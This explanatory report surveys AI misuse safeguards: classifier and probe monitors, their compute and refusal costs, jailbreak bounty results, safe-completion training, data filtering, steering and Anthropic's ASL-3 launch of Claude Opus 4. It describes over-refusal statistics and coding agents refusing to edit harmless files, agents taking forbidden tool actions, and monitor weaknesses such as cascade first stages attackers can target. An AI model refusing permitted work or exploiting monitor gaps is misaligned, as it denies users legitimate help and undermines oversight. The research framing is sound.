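| Harmless material | Effect of the chemical-weapons classifiers |
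|---|---|
| Random Claude.ai conversations | 0.38 points more refusals |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a general exam benchmark | 1.5% flagged |
| Real users' conversations about chemistry | 3.4% blocked, on top of the 3.6% that Claude refused itself |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a graduate-level benchmark | 26% flagged |

The classifiers nearly doubled the refusal rate for people who chatted about chemistry, and they flagged about one in four questions at the level of a doctoral student. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers generally make fewer of these mistakes, which suggests that the small ones are too weak at advanced chemistry to identify what is dangerous. A larger classifier would therefore serve chemists better but cost more to run.

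Using Anthropic's public prices and 1,000 real exchanges, Sharma and colleagues estimated that the improved system needed 23.7% more compute than the model alone. The average request in those exchanges was 19,323 tokens long and the average answer was 607, so about 97% of the text the classifiers processed was user input.

In February 2025 Anthropic gave the public a week to try to get a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. It counted 339 participants who got past at least one question, and estimated that together they spent about 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

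The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader immediately told participants whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to test it in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could have patched them and investigated accounts that repeatedly triggered them. Even so, the result limited what the company could claim. The classifiers made a universal jailbreak hard to find, but a large enough group of motivated people still found one.

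### Reusing the model's own computation

Most of the extra computing was spent reading requests that the main model had to read anyway. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, tested whether a monitor could reuse the main model's processing of those requests.

The cheapest monitor they tried was a linear probe. At each token, the probe takes the model's internal activations *h*ₜ, multiplies them by a set of learned weights *w*, and turns the sum into a score *s*ₜ between 0 and 1. The difficulty is how to combine the scores. An average over the whole request works badly on long inputs, because a short dangerous passage disappears among thousands of harmless tokens. They therefore used a moving average that gives half its weight to the newest token,

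*e*ₜ = 0.5*s*ₜ + 0.5*e*ₜ₋₁

and judged the request by the highest value it reached. This probe performed about as well as a separate classifier that needs 2% of the main model's computing, while adding perhaps 0.1%. Another monitor, a copy of the main model's last layer retrained as a classifier, did about as well as a separate classifier that needs 25%, for roughly 4%. These costs are illustrative, since Anthropic keeps the real ones confidential.

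The researchers also put cheap monitors in front of an expensive classifier. In such a cascade, the cheap stage reads everything and passes on only what looks suspicious, so

cost = cost of cheap stage + share escalated × cost of expensive stage

If the first stage uses 0.1% of the main model's computing and escalates 5% of traffic to a classifier as large as the main model, the total is 0.1% + 0.05 × 100% = 5.1% of the main model's computing. The best cascades reduced computing more than tenfold with no significant loss of accuracy, but the researchers had tested them only against attacks designed for other classifiers. A cascade gives attackers a new target, the first stage, because a request that it wrongly clears never reaches the stronger classifier.

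### The 2026 system

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, built a working safeguard from these ideas and had people attack it. In the 2025 design, the input classifier checked only the request and the output classifier checked only the answer, so they could miss an answer that looks harmless unless it is read alongside the question. The researchers replaced both classifiers with an exchange classifier, which checks the answer as the model writes it, in the context of the request.

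The exchange classifier was more robust but needed 50% more compute than the 2025 design. The next version was a cascade of two language models, the first about a third of the size of the second. The small model screened all traffic and escalated about 10% of it to the large one. If running the large model on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, the small model takes about 0.33 and the escalated traffic another 0.1, so the first stage accounts for about 77% of the total. To save much more, the developers needed a first stage that used almost no compute.

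In the final version, a linear probe takes that place. It reads activations from every layer of the model and smooths its scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word can't trigger it. Its training gives the most weight to the tokens that look most harmful, because otherwise the probe would learn to flag the harmless opening of any conversation that later turned harmful. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that such a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate language model.

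The probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic to an external classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines their scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier. The combination works better than either one alone because they tend to make different mistakes.

Cunningham and colleagues compared the designs by counting high-risk vulnerabilities. An attack counted as one if it drew answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions and those answers were at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

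| Design | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack queries | Vulnerabilities found / queries | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 13 / 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 2 / 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 5 / 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe plus external classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 1 / 198,000 | 0.050% |

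The exchange classifier cut both vulnerabilities and refusals by about half, which shows that greater safety does not always reduce helpfulness. Seeing the question and answer together can help a classifier catch more attacks and clear more innocent users. The cascade kept both improvements with less than a fifth of the exchange classifier's compute. With the final design, vulnerabilities fell by about 40%, but refusals rose by about the same proportion. The probe may partly explain the rise in refusals, since in separate tests it flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did.

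Within any single classifier design, a stricter threshold blocks more attacks but also more innocent users. But a company that says its users must accept more refusals for safety should first show that no better classifier is available.

Anthropic does not disclose how many ordinary requests the refusal figures are based on, but the vulnerability figures rest on very few events. At the cascade's rate, 198,000 attack queries would produce between one and two vulnerabilities, so finding one in the final system is little evidence of an improvement. The conditions also changed between tests. The designs guarded different Claude models, and for the later designs Anthropic raised the top reward, replaced half of the questions and gave attackers sample questions with the grading criteria. There is reasonable evidence that the newer designs are more robust than the 2025 one, but how the newer designs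 rank against each other is uncertain.

No attacker found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours. Participants in the 2025 public challenge spent more than twice that time and found one. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade of two language models, using automated tools and considerable effort.

### How large the improvement was

*Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's summary for a general audience, reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on harmless queries and calls this an 87% drop from the original system. That calculation compares 0.05% with the 2025 study's increase of 0.38 percentage points, which was measured on 5,000 conversations and was not statistically significant. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the 2025 design and ran it on live traffic, its refusal rate was 0.073%. The drop from that rate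 to 0.05% is about 32%.

The 0.05% figure is the share of all queries that the system refused, including any it was right to refuse. Harmful requests are rare, so including them probably makes little difference. Cunningham and colleagues say they measured the rate in a month-long shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the classifiers ran on real traffic, but elsewhere in the paper they attribute the refusal rates to the first week after deployment.

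The saving in computing is much larger and less open to dispute. The final system needs 3.5% of the computing that the 2025 design needed. If that design added about 24% to the computing needed to run the model, the new one adds a little under 1%, which agrees with Anthropic's figure of roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4 traffic. Part of the saving came from a newer classifier and more efficient software, not from probes. In the cascade of two language models, these two changes had already cut the added computing to a third before the developers added a first stage that needs little computing.

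All of these refusal rates come from one company's customers, few of whom ever mention the subject the filters cover. Neither study reports separate results for chemists or biologists on the 2026 system, so nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the share of graduate-level chemistry questions refused has fallen from 26%. Neither study measured the filters' effect on long coding tasks.

### Coding and security work

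Filters for cyberattacks are much more likely to affect programmers, and two other companies have tested probes for this purpose. At Google DeepMind, Kramár, Engels and colleagues trained probes to detect requests for help with attacks (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). They tested the probes on real coding prompts, on the same kind of prompt padded with source code to an average of over 900,000 tokens, and on harmless security questions, such as requests to check code for vulnerabilities.

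| Classifier | Coding prompts flagged | Very long coding prompts flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Short attack prompts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe with moving average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 16.8% | 11.4% |
| Google DeepMind's selected probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 6.7% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 0.3% | 0.7% | 14.1% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as classifier | 0.2% | 0.2% | 6.7% | 16.0% |

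The simple linear probe, which was trained only on short prompts, flagged 13.6% of the very long ones, because a million tokens offer many chances for a stray high score. The selected probe uses the highest average score within short windows of text and gives more weight to the most relevant tokens, which solved most of the problem without compute-intensive training on long inputs. Anthropic trains its linear probes differently, so this rate doesn't apply to them, but it shows that a low refusal rate on short conversations doesn't guarantee a low rate for an assistant that reads a whole codebase.

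Even the best classifiers flagged about one in fifteen harmless security questions. This was partly because Kramár and colleagues, when setting the thresholds, counted a false flag on an ordinary prompt 25 times as heavily as one on a security question. That weighting makes sense for a product with far more ordinary users than security specialists, but it means the specialists get most of the refusals.

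They also built a cascade that sends a prompt to Gemini 2.5 Flash only when the probe's result is inconclusive, which happens for about 8% of prompts. The cascade cost about one-fiftieth as much as Flash alone and made fewer errors, though the margins of error overlap. Google has since put probes of this kind into Gemini. The study examined only users' requests, so it did not test whether a probe can detect when a model starts helping with an attack halfway through a task.

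Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) also tested that in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. They work at Reflection AI, which makes a model called Beam. Their probe keeps a running memory of the session as Beam reads and writes. They trained it on over a million labelled passages from long sessions in which models used software tools. Another AI system supplied the labels, so the detection rates depend partly on how that system labelled the passages.

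They tried two thresholds, one meant to flag at most 1% of the harmless sessions in their calibration data and one meant to flag at most 5%:

| | 1% setting | 5% setting |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful passages detected | 65.0% | 93.1% |
| Real, harmless coding sessions flagged | 0.09% | 0.56% |
| Harmless security requests flagged | 2.0% | 5.7% |

The coding sessions come closest to a direct test of long programming work. There were 3,217, some as long as a million tokens, and the probe flagged about 3 at the first setting and 18 at the second. These rates are per session, not per exchange, but they average over mostly routine programming. At the 5% setting, a harmless security request was about ten times as likely to trigger the probe as an entire coding session.

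Alfano and colleagues also measured the probe's effect on speed, which estimates based only on the amount of arithmetic leave out. With 64 people using Beam at once on four processors, the probe reduced the model's rate of output by 4.8% and lengthened the typical wait for the first word from 288 to 385 milliseconds. When the probe ran on its own processor, it reduced the rate by only 0.6%, but the company had to pay for a fifth processor.

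## Safeguards trained into the model, and their effect on refusals and coding

Developers can build safeguards into the model itself as well as adding external classifiers. They can train it to refuse or to give only the safe part of an answer, remove dangerous material from its training data, or adjust its internal activations while it runs. Unlike a classifier, which changes nothing unless it is triggered, these methods can affect every answer, including answers about spreadsheets and web pages. Ordinary work may get worse without a refusal to alert the user, as later happened with a hidden safeguard on Claude Fable 5.

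### What the over-refusal tests measure

XSTest is a set of safe prompts that look risky, such as a question about how to "kill" a frozen computer program. OR-Bench is a larger set of such prompts, and its subset OR-Bench-Hard contains those that models are especially likely to refuse. OR-Bench classifies replies as direct answers, direct refusals or indirect refusals, which offer other suggestions without answering the question.

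A model's refusal rate can vary greatly between tests, so a single result can be misleading. In *Constitutional Adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) measured refusal rates of 5.0% on XSTest and 76.4% on OR-Bench-Hard for Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model.

Models also differ widely on the same test. On the paraphrase clusters that Anonto and colleagues built, Qwen 2.5 7B refused 1.9% of prompts and Llama 2 13B refused 62.2%. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B each refused about 4.7%. But by the study's measure, 41% of Mistral's refusals severely contradicted its acceptance of similar prompts, compared with 0.4% of Qwen 3's.

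### Refusal training and safe completions

Refusal training teaches a model to judge the user's apparent intent, which makes it sensitive to wording. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's o3, which refused a request that began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance" but fully answered a request for the same figures worded as an engineering problem.

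Safe-completion training, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, judges the answer instead. Developers first fine-tune the model on examples of three kinds of reply: a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. They then use reinforcement learning with the reward

*r* = *h* × *s*

where *h* is helpfulness and *s* is safety, both between 0 and 1. Useful alternatives can earn a high *h* even if the reply doesn't do what the user asked. As an illustration, a detailed but dangerous answer with *h* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.1 earns 0.09, and a bare refusal with *h* = 0.1 and *s* = 1 earns 0.1. A safe general answer with *h* = 0.6 and *s* = 1 earns 0.6, so the model learns to prefer it.

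OpenAI tested the method on two versions of a model similar to its o4-mini, which differed only in their safety training. Both answered about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, and an AI grader scored the helpfulness of each safe answer from 1 to 4. The version trained with safe completions scored slightly higher on harmless and dual-use prompts. It scored more than a point higher on malicious ones, where it offered safety advice or alternatives instead of just refusing, but that gain is of little use to legitimate users. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, some of them harmless, helpfulness rose by about half a point with no loss of safety.

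Human judgements are an important check on the grader's scores, because its scale gives credit for suggesting alternatives, which the training also rewards. Reviewers compared the two versions' answers to 2,000 prompts and found the safe-completion version more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained version more helpful 30% of the time. They rated 90% of the safe-completion version's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained version's.

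This is good evidence that safe completions reduce helpfulness less than refusals do. It doesn't show how much either method reduces helpfulness compared with no safety training. The prompts were all on sensitive subjects, so it also doesn't show the effect on routine programming.

The evidence on coding is mixed. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term "safety tax" for general ability lost through safety training, including code completion. It cites an experiment on a reasoning model in which greater safety came with larger losses of general ability. But *PurpCode* (2025), which trained a coding model to be safer, found that its performance rose 3% on one programming benchmark, HumanEval+, and fell 3% on another, MBPP+.

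*PurpCode* also tested an earlier training method, SafeCoder, which did well on safety benchmarks largely because it over-refused. On a test that required code to be both secure and functional, its performance fell by a factor of 2.4. A model can therefore score well on a safety benchmark by refusing to write code, if the benchmark doesn't check whether the code works.

Models are especially likely to refuse security specialists. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) found that models refused requests from legitimate cyber defenders 2.72 times as often when they contained words such as "exploit" or "payload" as when they were neutral. Models refused 43.8% of requests about hardening systems against attack, 34.3% of those about analysing malware and 22.7% of those about assessing vulnerabilities. Users who said they were authorised got more refusals, possibly because jailbreak prompts often include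 the same claim. A model can't verify that claim from the prompt, which is a good reason for trusted access programmes to vet people outside the conversation.

### Removing dangerous material from the training data

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the model. Data filtering is meant to keep the model from acquiring that knowledge during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns from vast amounts of text.

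O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on data filtered to remove material on biological threats. A keyword list flagged suspicious documents. The strict version of the filter removed all of them, about 8% of documents in the main phase of pretraining and 9% in a shorter final phase. In the milder version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the final phase and cleared almost half. Running this classifier took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

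The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, over ten times as much as the best existing methods withstood. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and general knowledge outside biology. None of these tests required writing code.

When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models used it about as well as unfiltered ones. This is a weakness of filtering for agents with search tools, which may find such passages themselves. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a company could also make use of this by giving only trusted users' models access to a database of the missing knowledge.

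Anthropic's experiment covered a wider range of weapons and did include code. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report that accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing would score 25%, the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over chance:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 0.33

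They found no significant loss in general knowledge, prose or code. But they measured code by how well the model predicted existing programs, and a model could still do this well while getting worse at writing working programs. When they made the filter too strict, the main loss was in harmless chemistry and biology.

Chen and colleagues also found that their best classifier on artificial test documents failed when they added it to the filter for real training data. The resulting model had slightly more knowledge about weapons than one trained on unfiltered data.

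Filtering whole documents out of training data discards a lot of harmless text, because a useful article may contain only one dangerous sentence. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve ability in biology, a neighbouring subject. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced biology ability less than document filtering did. With token filtering, their largest model (1.8 billion parameters) predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss on biology or other subjects.

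Filtering thus makes a model less useful mainly to people who work in the filtered subject. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes the same pattern in ESM3-open, a model of proteins. Filtering made it much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but hardly affected its predictions for other proteins. This suggests that filtering out biology would do little harm to a model's coding. Filtering out material on cyberattacks may do more, because knowledge of how to attack software overlaps heavily with knowledge of how to write it, but none of these experiments tested that.

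*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) went beyond filtering by interleaving normal training on filtered data with steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text. With a billion-parameter model, an attacker needed over 20 times as much further training to match an unfiltered model on medical text as they would have needed after filtering alone. Stronger suppression somewhat reduced what else the model retained, though this trade-off improved with model size.

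Another approach restricts access to hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) trains a model to answer hazardous questions only when the company's software adds a special marker, and to refuse otherwise. The company could add the marker for vetted users. But the knowledge remains in the weights, so anyone who bypasses the marker can use it.

Companies disclose little about how they filter training data. OpenAI said it had filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of an open-weight model, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). But Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, complained that the large companies "don't really tell you anything" about such work. Outsiders also can't measure how much a filter reduces helpfulness by comparing the same model with and without it, because the filter can't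 be switched off after training. They would need a second model trained from scratch on the unfiltered data.

### Early or late in pretraining

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) rewrote harmful training text instead of only deleting it. They added explanations of the danger, turned the worst passages into examples of refusals and, in some versions, marked harmful text with a warning tag. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens and introduced this material at different points in training. Each model saw only safe text until then.

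| Rewritten material introduced | Average of seven capability tests | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Trivia (TriviaQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the start | 37.2% | 7.4% | 12.7% |
| After 20% of training | 36.7% | 6.1% | 10.0% |
| After 60% of training | 35.6% | 5.5% | 5.8% |
| Never (safe text only) | 36.1% | 4.9% | 6.0% |

Starting early did not reduce capability and may have improved it slightly. It also made the models a little more willing to follow harmless instructions. However, the models that started early were also trained on more of the rewritten text, so the benefit may have come from the amount or quality of that text rather than the timing.

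The safest time to introduce the safeguards depended on how the model generated its answers. With ordinary sampling, starting after 20% or 60% of training was generally safest. With SafeBeam, a method that drafts several continuations and drops those most likely to produce the warning tag, starting at the beginning worked best, but an early start slightly increased over-refusal.

Before any further training, the models trained only on safe text were the least safe with ordinary sampling, perhaps because they had never learned to recognise harmful requests. By contrast, Rathi and Radford found that models trained on token-filtered data learned to refuse medical questions better than models trained on unfiltered data. Removing knowledge of a subject may therefore affect refusals differently from removing harmful text in general.

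These results are weak evidence about frontier models. The best of Sam's models solved 7.4% of the school mathematics problems, while Qwen3.5-4B solves 96%. None of the seven tests measured coding.

### Steering activations

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs, usually by adding a fixed vector *v* to the activations *h* at each token:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

To make a model more cautious, developers can average its activations on harmful prompts that it refuses and subtract its average activations on harmless prompts that it answers. They then multiply the result, a "refusal direction" *v*, by a number α that sets the strength, and add it to the activations at every token, including the tokens of a program.

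Lowet and Kurzeja built a more elaborate version, which they call a constitutional adapter. They had Claude write about 18,000 stories and advice conversations that illustrate the principles in Anthropic's constitution for its models, and a similar control set based on a handbook about careful work, with nothing about values. They used each set to train a small add-on, then subtracted the control add-on from the other to isolate the effect of the values. One kind of add-on changes some of the model's weights, and the other adds vectors whose strength depends on the current activations.

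In tests on Qwen3.5-4B, the adapters improved the success rate against jailbreaks spread over several messages by about 30 points, more than three times the improvement from plain refusal steering. The costs, averaged over three training runs for each add-on, were very uneven:

| Change in score, in points | Knowledge (MMLU) | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Coding (BigCodeBench) | Tool use (BFCL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
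| Unmodified model's score | 73.8 | 96.2 | 45.8 | 78.3 |
| Refusal steering | −0.5 | −0.1 | −1.9 | −0.9 |
| Constitutional adapter (activations) | −2.9 | −4.6 | −7.7 | −13.1 |
| Constitutional adapter (weights) | −4.2 | −2.2 | −20.8 | −14.3 |
| Control add-on (activations) | −4.7 | −1.7 | −8.4 | −33.4 |
| Control add-on (weights) | −2.9 | 0.0 | −6.6 | −9.8 |

The adapters' losses in knowledge and mathematics were small and close to the margin of error. In coding, the weight-based adapter lost 45% of the tasks that the unmodified model could solve (20.8 / 45.8).

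The refusal tests did not predict the coding losses. Lowet and Kurzeja report that refusal steering and the adapters increased refusals of harmless prompts by 10 to 18 points, yet refusal steering had almost no measurable effect on coding. The control add-ons sharply reduced refusals overall but still lowered coding scores by 7 to 8 points. Much of the damage therefore seems to come from training on this kind of artificial text rather than from caution. Results also varied widely between individual runs, with the adapters increasing refusals on XSTest by 7 to 35 points.

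Lowet and Kurzeja suggest that a company could turn up the strength only in suspicious sessions. Most users would then avoid the weaker model, but innocent users whose sessions were wrongly flagged would still get it.

It is unclear how far the results apply to other models. The effects were somewhat smaller and more variable in three other open models, all with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Gupta, Saha and colleagues found in *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) that adding a refusal direction made Qwen and Llama models refuse harmless prompts but had no such effect on Mistral or Gemma.

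Researchers also cannot simply adjust for size. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) asked models questions about 16 countries and compared refusals on sensitive and harmless subjects. Across 17 models, it found no significant correlation between a model's size and its extra refusals on sensitive subjects. In the two model families it followed through training, each later stage of alignment training increased these extra refusals. A company therefore needs to test the model it plans to release, with the training that model has received.

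### From single prompts to an agent's work

Over-refusal tests usually grade the text of a reply to one prompt, whereas a coding agent uses tools over many steps. Gupta and colleagues wrote matching versions of requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, with and without tools. With tools, five open models took a forbidden action in 10% to 52% of the cases where they had refused the matching harmful request in chat. A model's refusals in chat therefore poorly predict what it will do as an agent. Steering towards refusal nearly eliminated the unsafe actions, but only at strengths that also suppressed harmless tool use or degraded the output.

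Refusals can also make an agent more cautious later. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) placed examples of refusals in a model's context before giving it ordinary tasks. Llama 3.3 70B refused 0.6% of these tasks with no earlier refusals, 8.2% after three and 12.8% after twenty. Qwen3-30B-A3B never refused more than 0.9%. In models like Llama, one justified refusal could make later false refusals more likely. Tests that use isolated prompts would not detect this effect.

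Agents also handle text they did not choose. A harmless task such as translating or summarising may involve a threatening message or malware. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) counts refusing such a task as over-refusal, however harmful the text is.

Coding agents sometimes refuse tasks that involve nothing sensitive. In *1GC-7RC* (2026), a benchmark of machine-learning research tasks, some agents refused to edit the harmless files they had been given. They gave reasons such as "I should not modify code I did not write" and typically finished without changing anything. The researchers added a note to every agent's instructions saying that the files belonged to the agent and that it should ignore system reminders suggesting otherwise, but Claude Opus 4.7 still refused in one run.

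## Claude Opus 4: protections applied before the threshold was confirmed

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025. It used ASL-3 safeguards for the first time on Opus 4 and kept Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 crossed the CBRN-3 threshold for helping people with basic technical training make weapons, but it could no longer rule this out.

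### The evidence on biological weapons

The public evidence is almost all about biology. Anthropic ran no chemical weapons tests of its own, and a US government agency tested for nuclear and radiological risks without publishing the results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the two models compares them with Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company's previous model:

| Test | Line set by Anthropic | Sonnet 3.7 | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
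|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial with novices, uplift over control group | Up to 2.8× acceptable; 5× or more a significant added risk | 1.53× | 1.70× | 2.53× |
| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules danger out; above 80% rules it in | Lower | 55% | 83% |
| Long virology task 2 | Same | Lower | 63.5% | 72% |
| Weapons questions answered at expert level | 27 of 33 | 18 | 17 | 17 |

Opus 4 was clearly stronger on the long tasks, in which a model used software tools to work through the steps of obtaining a pathogen. It scored 83% on one of them, above the upper line, but that was the best of five attempts. On another biology test, Anthropic preferred the average score because an attacker could not tell which of several answers was right. By the same reasoning, 83% would overstate the help an attacker would get.

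Other tests showed little or no gain. Opus 4 did no better than its predecessor on questions about weapons, though Anthropic considered the grading unreliable. No model could design DNA fragments that would both assemble correctly and evade DNA suppliers' screening. Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten human experts on a multiple-choice virology test, so the test could no longer rule out dangerous capability in a new model. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* questioned whether Anthropic's tests supported its decision, and noted that models had quickly reached top scores on most public biorisk benchmarks.

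Biosecurity specialists from the consultancy Deloitte also questioned the models over three days. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of acquiring a weapon, but made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. Some of Anthropic's other outside testers reported that it performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before.

### The uplift trial

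The planning trial was the most direct test of whether the model helped people. Groups of eight to ten outside participants had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. All groups had basic internet resources, and all except the control group also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans. Average scores were 25% (± 13 points) for the control group, 42% (± 11) for the Sonnet 4 group and 63% (± 13) for the Opus 4 group. Every participant made critical mistakes.

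Anthropic defined uplift as the ratio of the average scores, which was about 2.5 for Opus 4. This was below its 2.8× limit, but Anthropic judged the result too close to rule out danger. That was sensible, because the trial was too small to distinguish 2.5 from 2.8. If the ± figures are margins of error on the averages, the true ratio could be as low as 50/38 = 1.3 or as high as 76/12 = 6.3.

The trial also could not have confirmed the danger. The control group scored 25%, so even perfect plans would have given an uplift of only 4×, below the 5× cutoff. Anthropic's alternative cutoff, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, was also out of reach if it means the difference between the two groups' scores, which could be at most 0.75.

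Still, Anthropic was the only one of seven AI companies compared that had reported a human uplift trial, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025).

### Why Anthropic acted early

Before it had the final results for Opus 4, Anthropic decided to apply safeguards to its next top model. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it decided this after launching Sonnet 3.7, which had improved on some weapons-related tests. It wanted the safeguards to be ready before they were required and expected to need practice in running and refining them.

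The launch announcement also gives a commercial reason. The closer a model is to a threshold, the longer it takes to determine whether it has crossed that threshold, and Anthropic said that applying the higher standard early "simplifies model releases". The company could launch Opus 4 without waiting for a conclusive answer. Without the safeguards, Anthropic would probably have delayed the release rather than launched the model unprotected.

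Anthropic described the step as erring on the side of caution, but also said its policy required the higher standard for any model it had not shown to be sufficiently far below a threshold. On that reading, the company had little choice once its tests failed to show this for Opus 4. It promised to keep evaluating the model and said it might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold.

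### What Anthropic switched on

Constitutional Classifiers checked requests and answers in real time. The ASL-3 standard covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but at launch the classifiers covered only biological ones. Anthropic designed the classifiers to stop the model from guiding someone through a long weapons project, rather than to hide single facts that anyone can look up. Slower, more accurate classifiers checked conversations afterwards for signs of jailbreaks.

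Organisations with a legitimate need could apply for exemptions from the classifiers. Anthropic checked applicants' legitimacy, security and record of following its rules. It also paid outside researchers between $1,500 and $26,000 for each universal jailbreak they reported, and hired firms to look for jailbreaks on public forums and black markets.

When someone found a jailbreak, Anthropic could have a language model write many variations of it and retrain the classifiers on them. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a test of this method on about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming. Training on variations of the older half cut the success rate of attacks in the newer half from 11% to 0.53%. Building a new classifier took less than an hour, though deploying it could take days.

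To protect the weights, Anthropic added more than 100 security controls. An employee who wanted access to the weights needed a physical security key, a stated reason and a second person's approval. Company computers ran only approved software. Anthropic also began to limit how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights, though it called these limits preliminary. Because the weights are very large, stealing them over a slow connection would take a long time, and the unusual traffic might reveal the theft.

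### How much protection was enough

Anthropic's policy required safeguards to be "robust to persistent attempts" at misuse. The company interpreted this as putting significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm, and argued that the drawbacks of a stricter standard would outweigh its benefits. It expected a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on no more than one day in five to ten. Even at one day in ten, such a jailbreak would be available on about nine days of a three-month weapons project.

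Anthropic hoped that jailbreaks would also make the model's answers worse. It tested one jailbreak with 24 novices who had scientific or technical backgrounds and up to 16 hours to plan how to acquire a virus. Eight had only internet search, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had a protected model with a tool that applied an expert-written jailbreak. The group with the unprotected model did significantly better than the other two. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet group, even though it had an extra day because of technical problems.

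This is encouraging, but groups of eight are too small to show anything but a large difference. Anthropic warned against assuming that other jailbreaks degrade answers as much.

### No published measure of the cost to users

Anthropic published no figure for how the new safeguards affected ordinary use of Opus 4. It said it expected them to affect only "a narrow range of traffic". It also said the classifiers produced significantly fewer false positives than its research versions and required a moderate amount of extra computing.

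For clearly harmful requests, the system card compares the same model with and without the new safeguards, which raised the share of harmless responses from 98.43% to 98.76%. On harmless requests about sensitive subjects, Opus 4 refused 0.07%, compared with 0.45% for Sonnet 3.7, but the card gives this figure only for the model without the new safeguards. The figure therefore shows that the model itself had become less prone to over-refusal, but it does not measure the effect of the classifiers.

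There is no figure for coding either. The classifiers covered only biological weapons, so most programmers probably never triggered them. People who write software to analyse genetic data were more likely to.

Two results from Anthropic's safeguard tests suggest that the safeguards could make the model considerably less helpful to biologists, though neither measures how often real users are refused. In the experiment on retraining against jailbreaks, the false positive rate on graduate-level biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. On the virology test where models had beaten experts, the classifiers planned for release blocked either the question or its answer for 72.3% of the items. Anthropic counted this as good coverage of harmful subjects, but the test excluded some clearly hazardous information, and virologists may have legitimate reasons to ask similar questions.

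The exemptions helped some of these users. According to Anthropic, by February 2026 one large life sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other users also had them. These figures exclude a separate product for US government staff with security clearances. But at launch Anthropic offered exemptions only to organisations it had an established relationship with, so they were hard for a student or a small laboratory to get.

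### The dispute over changed commitments

On launch day, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accused the company of breaking its 2023 promise to define ASL-4, the next safety level, by the time it reached ASL-3. The promise included "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show when a model was getting close to ASL-4, and Anthropic had not published them when it released Opus 4.

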